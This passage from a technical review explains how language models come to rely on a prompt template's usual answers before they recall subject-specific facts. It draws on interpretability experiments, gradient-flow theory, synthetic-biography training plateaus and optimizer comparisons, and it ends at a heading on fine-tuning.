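Agarwal showed that middle layers encode the kind of fact to retrieve, and measured how many layers later the subject takes effect. The tests covered four models and eight families of prompts: capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. In each test, Agarwal copied the final token's state from one prompt into another at a single layer.

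To test for the relation, Agarwal used two prompts with the same subject. Moving a state from the prompt for France's language into the prompt for France's capital should change the output from "Paris" to "French". To test for the subject (which Agarwal calls the "entity"), Agarwal used prompts with the same relation, so a state from the prompt for Japan's capital should change "Paris" to "Tokyo". Agarwal counted the relation or subject as controlling the output from the first layer where more than 40% of such transfers succeeded, if the next layer tested also exceeded 40%.

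| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes control | Subject takes control | Gap | Gap with a 20% threshold | Gap with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

The relation came first in every model at thresholds of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The size of the gap is less certain because it varies with the threshold and Agarwal tested only every other layer. A gap of 10 to 16 layers is therefore five to eight steps between tested layers.

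The delay occurs because the model has information about the subject in its early layers but takes many layers to move it to the final token, where it makes the prediction. In those early layers, copying the state at the subject's own token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the final token changed it in about 2%. In late layers, the pattern reversed.

All eight templates mention the relation before the subject, as in "The capital of [X] is". That order might contribute to the gap, but it probably doesn't fully explain it, because Geva and colleagues found the same order of information flow when the subject came first.

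These results don't show that models learn templates before subjects during training. A single prediction passes through the layers in sequence with the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights of all the layers together. A model that learned about subjects first could end up with the same order across layers, because attention can't select the right fact about a subject until it has information about which fact to select. Finding out which develops first requires comparing these components across checkpoints.

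The order suggests that the model can still produce the template's usual answer when recall fails. Information about the relation is already at the final position, even if information about the subject arrives too weakly or not at all.

### Separating recall from guesses

The earlier count of shortcuts in CounterFact suggests that some of the correct answers that Geva and colleagues and Meng and colleagues studied may have been guesses. To see whether recall and guessing look different inside a model, Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of examples for four prediction scenarios for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They used seven relations and several wordings of each.

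| Scenario | Source of the prompts | Requirements for the prediction | Examples for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | None | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects | Right type of answer, but in the top three for only one wording | 3,282 |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects | In the top three for at least five wordings, and matches exactly one shortcut filter | 8,352 |
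| Exact fact recall | Better-known real subjects | Correct, in the top three for at least five wordings, and matches no shortcut filter | 1,322 |

Template reliance falls mainly under heuristics recall, which also includes guesses based on the form of a name. Some guesswork may also come from the template, since a model's default answer can depend on the prompt's exact wording.

They then repeated the causal tracing. For each internal state, they calculated how much of the probability lost to noise returned when they restored that state:

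(P_restored − P_noised) / |P_clean − P_noised|.

If noise lowers an answer's probability from 80% to 10%, and restoring one state raises it to 45%, that state recovers half of the loss. Expressing recovery as a fraction of the loss prevents the most confident predictions from dominating the average.

For exact fact recall, the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token showed a clear peak, as in the original study. For guesswork, the late layers at the final token mattered most. For heuristics recall, no position stood out. When Saynova and colleagues mixed these three sets in nearly equal numbers, the peak at the subject's last token reappeared, even though two thirds of the examples weren't exact fact recall. An average over many correct answers can therefore look like exact fact recall even when the model produced most of them in other ways.

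Blocking attention to the subject gave a similar contrast. In GPT-2 XL, it lowered the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact fact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had little effect for heuristics recall. It raised the probability of answers that the template filter had flagged, as one would expect if those answers came from the template and the name, if anything, made them less likely.

The recall examples in this comparison have fairly well-known subjects, while the heuristics examples all have invented ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from how familiar the names are rather than from how the model reached its answer.

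In their analysis of CounterFact, template defaults were also connected with a weak effect of the subject, even though the subjects are real rather than invented. Adding noise to the subject tended to lower the answer's probability less when the template filter had flagged the answer (a rank correlation of −0.41). Noise made the answer more likely for 22 of the 1,209 facts, and the filter had flagged 18 of them. One pattern among these was "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam".

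### Relation heads in correct recall

Correct recall also uses relation heads, which is an objection to treating them as evidence of a shortcut. Chughtai and colleagues found these heads in prompts that the model could answer, and for most relations, removing them did a lot of damage. A working model's internal state also contains plenty of information about the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a simple classifier on the vectors that attention heads add just before the answer. It reached up to 91% accuracy in identifying which of five relations a sentence expressed, compared with 20% by chance.

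The relation can also help a model use the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that changing the relation changes which heads read from the subject's last token. Removing the information that the most relation-sensitive of these heads read from the subject can change the model's top answer. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention depended on the relation in an interpretable way, so this process may matter more in some models than in others.

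The objection is correct, and a relation head alone doesn't show that a model is relying on the template. Template reliance requires that the template's contributions favour one answer over others of the same kind, and that the subject's contributions be too weak to change the outcome. The first condition seems to be common. The relation heads in Pythia-2.8B promoted some cities more than others, and this pattern changed little between subjects. The second condition distinguishes template reliance from recall. In the painter example, the template's row is the same whether the model answers Rome or London, so you couldn't tell the two cases apart by measuring only the relation heads.

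## Why gradient descent learns the template's usual answers first

Theorists have used models small enough to analyse mathematically to find out whether the template's contribution or the subject's develops first during training. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a simplified attention layer can go through a stage in which it predicts the usual answers for a relation regardless of the subject.

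Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would raise the loss. In this task, relations have larger gradients than subjects early in training, mainly because each relation occurs more often.

### Storing facts in a matrix

The analysis treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, which returns one item when given another. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Let e be the embedding of an input token and u the vector that the model uses to score an output token. To store two capitals, we can add one matrix for each pair:

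W = u(Paris) e(France)ᵀ + u(Tokyo) e(Japan)ᵀ.

If the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by e(France) gives exactly u(Paris), because the Japan term becomes zero.

At most d vectors with d entries can be at right angles to each other, which limits this exact scheme to d pairs. Random embeddings are only nearly at right angles, so each lookup picks up some noise from the other pairs. But Nichani and colleagues proved that the right answer still gets the top score for roughly d² pairs, about one for each number in the matrix. They also showed that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in their task if the number of weights in either its attention or its MLP grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. A model that ignores the subject partway through training may therefore have more than enough weights to store the facts.

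### A subject and a relation among noise

In the task, each subject-relation pair has one fixed answer. A training sequence contains one subject token and one relation token, which stands in for the template. These two appear at random positions among noise tokens, and the sequence ends with an end-of-sequence token. The model has to predict the answer that comes next. For example, "France" and "capital" might appear among a few dozen noise tokens, and the answer would be "Paris".

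No two relations share an answer, just as no capital city is also a president. S is the number of subjects, R is the number of relations, and D is the largest number of different answers any relation has.

For the proofs, Nichani and colleagues used a single attention head with fixed embeddings at right angles to each other. They also removed the softmax, the step that normally makes attention weights add up to 1. The logit of an answer a is then a sum over the tokens z in the sequence:

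logit(a) = Σ k(z) v(a, z).

Here k(z) is how strongly the final position attends to z, and v(a, z) is how much z raises the score of a. Training adjusts both. As in direct logit attribution, the total splits into contributions from the subject, the relation and everything else, but in this model the split is exact.

### Why the relation's weights grow first

All the weights start at very small positive values. Nichani and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps and averages over every possible sequence. For a subject or relation token z, the weights change at these rates:

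dv(a, z)/dt = p(z) k(z) [p*(a | z) − p̂(a | z)]

dk(z)/dt = p(z) Σₐ v(a, z) [p*(a | z) − p̂(a | z)]

In these equations, p(z) is the share of sequences that contain z, p*(a | z) is the share of those sequences whose right answer is a, and p̂(a | z) is the average probability the model assigns to a across those sequences.

The growth of k depends on v, and the growth of v depends on k. If the model hardly attends to a token, it learns that token's answers slowly, and if it has learned little about the token's answers, attention to the token also grows slowly. From a small start, this produces exponential growth at a rate of

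p(z) × ‖p*(· | z) − p₀‖,

where p₀ gives every answer the same probability, as the model does at the start. The second factor is the distance between that even spread and the true mix of answers for z.

The first factor is how often the model sees each token. With 16 subjects and 4 relations, 1,600 sequences contain each relation about 400 times, each subject about 100 times and each subject-relation pair about 25 times. All of the roughly 400 sequences with "capital" strengthen the link between that token and capital cities, whichever country they mention, while only about 100 sequences can strengthen any link between "France" and its answers.

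The second factor favours the subject a little. If each relation has eight equally common answers, knowing the relation narrows the 32 possible answers to eight, while knowing the subject narrows them to four. The distances are 0.31 for the relation and 0.47 for the subject. Multiplying these by the frequencies gives growth rates of 0.077 for the relation and 0.029 for the subject, so the relation's weights grow about 2.6 times as fast.

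Exponential growth turns this moderate advantage into a very large one. If the relation's and the subject's weights both start at 0.00001, the relation's grow 10,000-fold, to 0.1, while the subject's grow only about 34-fold, to 0.00034. Each token's contribution to a logit is a product of two weights, so the relation's contribution is by then almost 90,000 times as large as the subject's.

The same equations explain how the subject catches up. Once the model predicts the right mix of answers for each relation, the bracket for the relation is zero and its weights stop growing. The bracket for the subject hasn't changed. Averaged over the four relations, the model still gives each of the 32 answers the same probability, but only four are ever right for France. So the subject's weights keep growing at the same rate until they are large enough to affect the predictions.

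### What the theorems guarantee

One theorem states that the loss eventually falls to zero, so the model learns every fact. The sequential-learning theorem concerns the stage before that. It applies if

- every pair of subject and relation is equally common,
- S is at least 8R√(2D),
- the number of different noise tokens is at least 4R√(2D) times the sequence length, and
- the weights start small enough.

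Under these conditions, at some point in training the model's probabilities are arbitrarily close to p*(a | r), the true mix of answers for the relation r, on every sequence that contains r. The weights for subjects and noise tokens are all still close to zero at that point, so the model is almost exactly a subject-blind predictor.

The condition on S requires many subjects, such as 128 for 4 relations with 8 answers each. If every subject has its own answer, as with capitals, D equals S and the condition becomes S ≥ 128R², or 2,048 subjects for 4 relations. These thresholds are sufficient for the proof, but the same stage can occur with far fewer subjects.

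Small starting weights also lengthen the delay between learning the relation and learning the subject. Both this delay and the time a subject's weights need to reach a useful size grow logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. A model that starts with larger weights should have a shorter relation-only stage, or perhaps no noticeable one.

### The relation-only stage in an experiment

Nichani and colleagues trained the linear model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, starting every weight at 0.00001. The loss began near ln 32 (3.47 nats), the value when all 32 answers are equally probable. It then stalled at ln 8 (2.08 nats) before falling to zero. ln 8 is the entropy of eight equally common answers, so it is the lowest loss the model can reach without using the subject.

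They also plotted two partial losses to see what the model had learned at each stage. The relation-only loss counts any answer that is valid for the relation as correct, so for a question about France's capital it is −ln of the total probability on all capitals. The subject-only loss is −ln of the total probability on the answers to all questions about France, whatever the relation. When all answers are equally common, these definitions give the following values in nats.

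| Stage | Full loss | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.47 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Plateau | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subject-only loss is the same at the plateau as at the start. At the start, all 32 answers are equally likely, and four of them belong to France. By the plateau, the model has narrowed these to the eight capitals, which are equally likely and include one of France's answers. The total probability on France's answers is one eighth in both cases, so all of the improvement up to the plateau comes from the relation.

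Nichani and colleagues call this the "hallucination" stage, because the model would answer a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country. The term fits the output, which is plausible and usually wrong, but it fits the model's confidence less well. The model gives each capital a probability of only one in eight, which is exactly right for a prediction made without using the country.

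### From linear attention to ordinary transformers

A second experiment restored the softmax and used random embeddings on the same task. The relation-only loss again dropped to zero while the subject-only loss was still far from zero. This supports the linear result, because the order of learning stayed the same without two of the simplifications that had made the proof possible. The experiment still used a one-layer model on an artificial task, and Nichani and colleagues caution that the intermediate stage may look different when subjects don't greatly outnumber relations.

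Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found the same order in a more realistic setting. They trained a two-layer transformer on 256 subjects with eight types of answer. Eighty "grammar" tokens separated the subject from the answer, and the only clue to the type of answer was which grammar tokens tended to follow which. The model learned to give the right type of answer before it learned the exact answer.

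Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) relaxed the proofs' assumptions in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. They proved that gradient descent can learn a recall task with softmax attention, random embeddings, an MLP and a limited number of examples. But the proof covers only three gradient steps, and each sequence has only one informative token, so there is no relation to compare with a subject.

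Two features of real text could change when a model starts to use the subject. Names often have several tokens, and a model that must first combine "Marie" and "Curie" may take longer to use the subject. Subjects also differ in how often they occur. Since the growth rate is proportional to frequency, the linear model should start to use a famous name earlier than an obscure one, so the relation-only stage would end at different times for different subjects.

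### Heads that add and remove answers

Vasudeva and colleagues also worked out how an attention layer could combine the two sources once it has learned both. In their three-head construction, the relation head adds one point to every answer of the right type, and the subject head subtracts one point from every answer that doesn't belong to the subject. The grammar head handles predictions elsewhere in the sequence. For Marie Curie's birthplace, the scores would be as follows.

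| | Warsaw | London | physics | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject head | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Without the subject head, all birthplaces, including Warsaw and London, would tie. In the corresponding construction by Nichani and colleagues, the subject's part adds a point to Warsaw and physics instead of removing one from London and law. This raises every total by one point, which doesn't change the probabilities.

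When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer model with three heads, two of the heads closely matched the relation and subject heads of the construction. A different random start could instead lead to a subject head that adds points. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the heads matched the construction much less well, even though recall was still perfect. The construction therefore describes one way for a model to recall facts, but it doesn't explain why the model learns relations first, because the accompanying analysis of training starts from a model that already has these heads.

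### When relations share their answers

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that relations have separate answers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied the opposite case, in which every relation pairs the same set of subjects one-to-one with the same set of answers. They also let the model learn its embeddings.

In their construction, a subject's embedding contains the vectors for all of its answers, and a small MLP selects the one the relation calls for. Trained models seem to work similarly. After training, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP and replaced the subjects' embeddings with ones that encoded new facts. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, which suggests that the MLP had learned to select answers and that the embeddings stored the facts.

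With shared answers, every answer is equally common for every relation, so knowing the relation alone doesn't help identify the right answer, and the distance in the growth-rate formula is zero for relations. If there are 16 relations, knowing the subject narrows 4,096 answers to at most 16. The formula comes from a simpler model, but it suggests that a relation-only plateau can't occur here and that the subject should affect the model's predictions before the relation does.

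The errors of models with too little capacity fit this reasoning, though Ravfogel and colleagues didn't track the order of learning. A model with 48-dimensional embeddings got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as "Chicago" for "Barack Obama was born in". Only 0.4% of random errors would be of this kind, which is the reverse of template reliance.

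Real relations fall between these extremes. Birthplaces and fields of science have no answers in common, so knowing which relation a template expresses narrows the answer a lot. This helps much less with birthplaces and places of death, which are mostly the same cities.

### How a subject's embedding learns its answers

When a model trains on "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", its target is "was" at "Curie" and "Warsaw" only at "in". The error in predicting "Warsaw" can change the embedding of "Curie" only if the gradient travels back through the attention from "in" to the name.

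Ravfogel and colleagues propose this to explain a result from a one-layer model they trained on about 184,000 sentences covering 42 relations. For each relation, they fitted a linear map to predict the answer from the model's representation of the subject, then tested it on other subjects. The maps were right 71% of the time when they used the subject's embeddings and 52% when they used the states after the layer. According to the researchers, gradients from the answer position put information about the answers into the embeddings, while the layer's output at the subject mainly serves to predict the next word of the template.

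They didn't test this by blocking the gradient, so it remains a plausible interpretation. It matches the equations for linear attention, where v(a, z) grows in proportion to k(z). In both cases, a model that barely attends to the subject gets only a weak signal for learning the subject's answers. Early reliance on the template can therefore last a long time, even though using the subject would lower the loss.

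### The optimizer can change the order

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They use optimizers such as Adam and Muon, which rescale the gradient before changing the weights. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) analysed idealised versions of gradient descent, Adam and Muon on Nichani and colleagues' task, with a different answer for every pair of subject and relation.

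With gradient flow, learning the subject's part of the prediction takes about √(S/R) times as long as learning the relation's part, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The growth rates above suggest why the ratio is √(S/R) rather than S/R. Each relation occurs S/R times as often as each subject, but its signal is weaker by a factor of about √(S/R) because it has S possible answers while a subject has only R. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, the initial growth rates differ by a factor of 1.95, and Li and colleagues observed learning times that differed by a factor of about 2.

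Muon splits the update to a weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same size. Frequent relations then lose most of their advantage, and the ratio stays near 1 however many subjects there are. The idealised Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. If each association has its own weight, relations and subjects take similar times to learn. If the embeddings make associations share weights, the model can learn the subject long after the relation, or even before it.

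A relation's greater frequency therefore does not guarantee a relation-only stage under every optimizer. Whether full language models go through such a stage is an empirical question, and those trained on synthetic biographies show a similar plateau.

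## The plateau before individual facts are learned, and what shortens it

Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on biographies of invented people to find out when a model starts to use the name in a prompt. They adapted a dataset by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li so that every answer in a biography tests recall. This let them track a model's knowledge throughout training without teaching it to answer questions.

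### Biographies of invented people

Each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers drew every attribute independently from a fixed set of options, including 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors and 500 companies.

Each biography has one sentence for each attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", and the sentences are in random order. Every sentence gives the full name and the kind of fact before the answer, so a model that had learned every fact about these people could predict each answer with certainty.

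Each attribute has 25 templates. For each person, the model trains on 20 of them and is tested on the other five. The five differ from person to person, so a test sentence combines a name and a template that the model has seen, but never together. The researchers also generated a new biography each time a person came up. A model therefore can't score well just by memorising sentences.

The loss on an attribute is the sum of −ln p over the answer's tokens. A predictor that ignores the subject has a loss of ln 100 (4.6 nats) on a major and ln 800 (6.7 nats) on a city, and averages about 6.8 nats over the six attributes.

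The main model had eight layers and 44 million parameters. In a standard run, it trained for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step drawn from 64,000 people, so each person appeared on average once every 500 steps, or 32 times in all.

### Three phases of learning

The loss first fell quickly to the level of the subject-blind predictor. By then the model had learned which answers go with each kind of fact, but nothing about individuals. The loss then stayed at that level for a long time, which is the plateau. Finally, it fell further as the model learned which answers belonged to which people.

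Accuracy was close to zero throughout the plateau. When 800 cities are equally common, a predictor that ignores the name is right about once in 800 times. Template reliance is therefore much easier to see here than on LAMA, where a model can score fairly well by guessing common answers.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. The three phases also appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes (up to 400 million parameters), and in a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

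Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found a plateau in Pythia-160M trained on a different set of biographies. The plateau appeared whether each of the 100,000 people had one biography or several. They attribute it to template tokens occurring more often than names, as in the theory of the relation-only stage.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, its loss on these people rose above the baseline because it had begun to give confident wrong answers. It was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data. A model that stops relying on the template can therefore get worse at predicting facts about people it wasn't trained on.

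### Training with attention from a checkpoint

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau lasts until the model has developed attention that carries information from the name to the answer, because the learning signal at the name is weak until then. They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

1. They trained a reference model normally and saved checkpoints at several points, including steps 500 and 1,000.
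2. They started training again from the same initial weights.
3. For each training text, they also ran one of the checkpoints and recorded its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position attends to each earlier position.
4. They made the new model use these patterns instead of its own. Training changed the new model's other weights but left the checkpoint as it was.
5. They repeated the experiment with other checkpoints and compared how well the new models learned.

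Activation patching changes an internal state during a single prediction. Here the replacement lasts for a whole training run, so the result shows how useful a set of attention patterns is for learning.

When the new model used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau, it had no plateau. Most of the improvement between checkpoints came during the reference model's plateau, so the reference model's attention was becoming more useful even though its loss hardly changed.

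The patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, making learning considerably slower than an untrained model's patterns did. At that stage, the reference model had been learning which answers go with each kind of fact. When it predicted the first token of an answer, it attended mostly to the words that indicate the attribute and very little to the name. An untrained model spreads its attention fairly evenly, so the name gets some of it. Learning the template's usual answers can therefore make it harder, for a while, to learn about the subject.

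Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau, which fits this explanation. The patching experiment shows that the patterns affect learning, but the link with attention to names is only a correlation. As the researchers acknowledge, attention weights also don't show what information a head takes from a token.

Another component of recall, the attention that combines the parts of a name at its last token, developed within a few hundred steps. It is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the plateau, at least in this dataset.

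### Too little evidence or too weak a gradient

Zucchet and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the plateau. One is that a model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the answers depend on who the person is. The other is that the model may be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction, so gradient descent makes slow progress even though much lower losses are possible.

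They regard the plateau's near-linear growth with the number of people as support for the statistical explanation. With twice as many people, it takes twice as many training steps for each person to appear a given number of times.

But slow optimisation could produce the same growth. In Nichani and colleagues' linear attention model, doubling the number of subjects makes each one half as frequent, so its weights grow half as fast. Their analysis averages over every possible training sequence, so the delay can't come from a shortage of evidence.

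In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found another plateau that doesn't depend on a shortage of evidence. In their task, only one of the T tokens in a sequence determines the output. A simplified model has to learn which position to attend to and how to convert the token there into the right output.

As in the linear attention model, attention to the relevant token and the weights that process it speed up each other's learning. Both start slowly, because the token gets only 1/T of the attention at first, and then the loss drops suddenly. The time needed to leave the plateau is approximately

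(T√d / 2) × ln(εT√d),

where d is the number of entries in each token's vector and ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall. Doubling the length of the sequence slightly more than doubles the delay. Two-layer transformers trained with Adam also showed a sudden drop, and their plateaus also grew with T and d, though at different rates.

The attention-patching experiment is further evidence against a purely statistical explanation. The new models had no more biographies of each person than an ordinary model, yet the plateau disappeared when they used good attention patterns. A model must therefore be able to start learning about a person after seeing them only a few times, provided that it already attends to names.

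Evidence may still matter in a different way. The model that produced the good patterns had already trained on many biographies, and it may have needed them to detect that names matter at all. If so, a model in the plateau lacks evidence about names in general, which it could get from a fairly small group of people.

### Unequal frequencies and a changing population

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether seeing some people more often would help by making the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^(−α). An α of 0 makes everyone equally common, and an α of 1 gives Zipf's law, a very unequal distribution. With 64,000 people and an α of 0.7, the most common 1% account for about 23% of the biographies, and the least common half account for about 19%.

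The plateau was shortest with an α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Higher values made it longer, probably because the model overfitted to a few people who appeared very often in the training data.

Zucchet and colleagues' analysis of sparse attention suggests why repetition can help with examples that aren't repeated. If the same token appears in the relevant position in a proportion p of the examples, the predicted plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²). For d = 64 and p = 0.2, it is about 44% shorter. The model quickly learns to process the repeated token, which improves its attention to that position and so helps it learn about other tokens.

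After the plateau, unequal frequencies become a disadvantage. The model has learned to attend to names, but it still has to store facts about each person, and rare people appear too seldom in the training data. The best α was therefore higher for larger populations and shorter training runs, where the plateau would otherwise take up a larger share of training.

Changing the distribution during training reduces this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues tested a method they call a warm-up, in which the model trains first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. The best warm-up they tried gave 94.92% accuracy with 128,000 people and 16,000 steps.

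Some of this benefit might have come from concentrating on fewer people. To test this, the researchers trained a model on a fixed group of 83,000 people for the whole run. It reached 97.72% on that group, which would be only 63.26% of the full population, so the warm-up did much more than trade knowledge of some people for knowledge of others. The exact gain is less certain, because the researchers ran each configuration only once and selected the best of several warm-ups.

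In the slides for a talk about this work, Zucchet and colleagues suggest that models forget data from early in the plateau. But the warm-up shows that early data can have a lasting benefit, because what the model learned about where to attend can help it learn later facts even if it forgets the early ones. The slides also suggest that large language models might learn recall faster because internet text is so unbalanced, but the researchers didn't test this.

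### How many templates each fact appears in

The wording of the training text matters, as does the frequency of the names. In the biography experiments, learning depended on shuffling the sentence order and having at least some variety in the templates.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied this variety in a simpler setting. Each of the 100 facts was a pair of tokens, comparable to a subject with a single answer. Each of the 10 templates was a random process that produced filler tokens around two slots for the fact. A fact could appear in one to nine templates, but its total number of appearances stayed roughly the same. They tested four-layer transformers on combinations of facts and templates both seen and unseen in training.

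The models always reached perfect recall on combinations of fact and template seen in training, but they took longer when each fact appeared in more templates. On new combinations, they often could not use facts that had appeared in only one or two templates, however long they trained. When the slots were in the same place in every template, though, low variety caused only a small delay.

The best amount of variety depended on the length of training. After 3,000 steps, recall in new combinations was highest when facts had appeared in an intermediate number of templates. By 16,000 steps, the models trained with high variety had recovered from their slow start. Every model learned where to put a fact before learning which fact to put there.

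One possible reason for the failures is that low variety makes the template a clue to the answer. If each fact appears in one template, each template contains only about 10 of the 100 facts, so the template alone rules out about 90% of the answers. That clue misleads the model when a fact appears in a new template. If each fact appears in nine templates, each template contains about 90 facts and rules out only about 10% of the answers. Behnia and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

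Researchers tested whether better attention would let a model recall facts in new combinations by training it on low-variety data while imposing attention patterns from a model trained on high-variety data. The model learned where facts belong but still couldn't recall them in new combinations. Recall improved when the researchers also gave it the other model's unembedding layer, which converts the final state into scores for each token. The attention that removes the plateau in the biography experiments may therefore not be enough for a model to recall a fact however the prompt is worded.

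Wang and colleagues found a similar failure with their biographies. The table shows how often models predicted the first token of an answer correctly.

| Model | Biographies per person | Training wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 95.8% | 15.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 95.8% | 95.1% |

In the models trained on five biographies per person, names also received a larger share of attention. Wang and colleagues argue that extra biographies reduce attention to templates by making the answers that follow each one more varied. This may be only part of the explanation. With 100 templates for each attribute, each template already appeared with about 1,000 people when there was only one biography per person.

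A model that always sees a person in the same text may instead tie the answer to the whole passage, and then fail to retrieve it from the name in a new sentence. This would resemble the case of the invented capitals, which a model could recall only from certain prompts. The low scores alone don't show whether the models failed this way or gave the template's usual answers.

### Looking for the plateau in natural text

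Before the biography experiments, Chang, Park and colleagues studied how models learn new facts during ordinary training (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024). They took checkpoints of OLMo, an open family of language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on the original data, but inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different words.

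Each appearance of a passage immediately raised the probability of its facts, and the gain then gradually faded. It faded roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as much disappeared between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical passages produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains also faded faster.

The gains from each appearance were no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. They should have grown if the models had still been developing the attention needed for recall, so any general plateau in the 7-billion-parameter model was probably over by the first checkpoint. By comparison, a standard run on the synthetic biographies used at most about 1 billion tokens.

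The earliest checkpoint of the smaller model learned much less steadily. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can learn facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more. This could be a sign of a plateau, but the evidence is weak because the study didn't swap the subjects to test whether the higher probabilities depended on the subject or on the surrounding words.

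The fading also suggests that a model may never learn to retrieve some facts. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model loses what it gained from one exposure before the next. A model could therefore recall facts about famous people but still give the template's usual answers for obscure ones long after any general plateau has ended.

More recently, in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), Chan, Huang and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They looked for three strategies: choosing the country that had appeared more often in training, choosing by position in the question, and comparing the actual areas. At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's choices from these three factors. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much less accurate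 the regression became.

The first experiments used models with 163 million parameters, trained on natural text with different proportions of synthetic comparison sentences. In every case, the models' preference for the more frequent country peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000, after which their behavior depended on the data.

| Synthetic comparisons in the training data | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
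|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Continues to the end of training | Never develops |
| 0.1% | Short phase | Develops from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | No separate phase | Develops within 1,000 steps |

The researchers then analysed checkpoints of OLMo-2 models trained on natural text. For questions about country area, all four sizes (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B parameters) went from choosing by frequency to choosing by position. The 1B and 7B models never progressed beyond that. The 13B model began to compare areas correctly after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion.

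They also tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, asking for both the larger and the smaller item. At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent item is usually wrong. The early preference for frequent items therefore doesn't seem to be partial knowledge of the facts. Some phases were missing for some questions, but those that appeared mostly came in the same order.

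This shows that fairly large models can rely on simple statistics for a long time before they use the relevant facts. It doesn't show that they go through a template-only plateau in factual completion, because a comparison question contains both possible answers and a prompt like "[X] was born in" contains none. Choosing the more frequent country also depends on which countries are in the question, so it isn't template reliance. Choosing by position is closer, since it uses no facts about the countries, but the answer still changes when the names do. Chan and colleagues caution that tasks with other structures may not have the same phases.

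The difference between the tasks may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about unequal frequencies. Chan and colleagues found that making countries equally common weakened the model's early preference for frequent ones and helped it learn the correct comparison sooner. They cite the biography study as finding that more balanced data shortens the plateau, but that study found the opposite. In the comparison task, the model can use frequency as a shortcut, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text. In the biographies, how often a person appears is unrelated to where they were born, so repetition can help the model learn to use names without giving it a shortcut to the answer.

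## How fine-tuning can teach a model to disregard the subject

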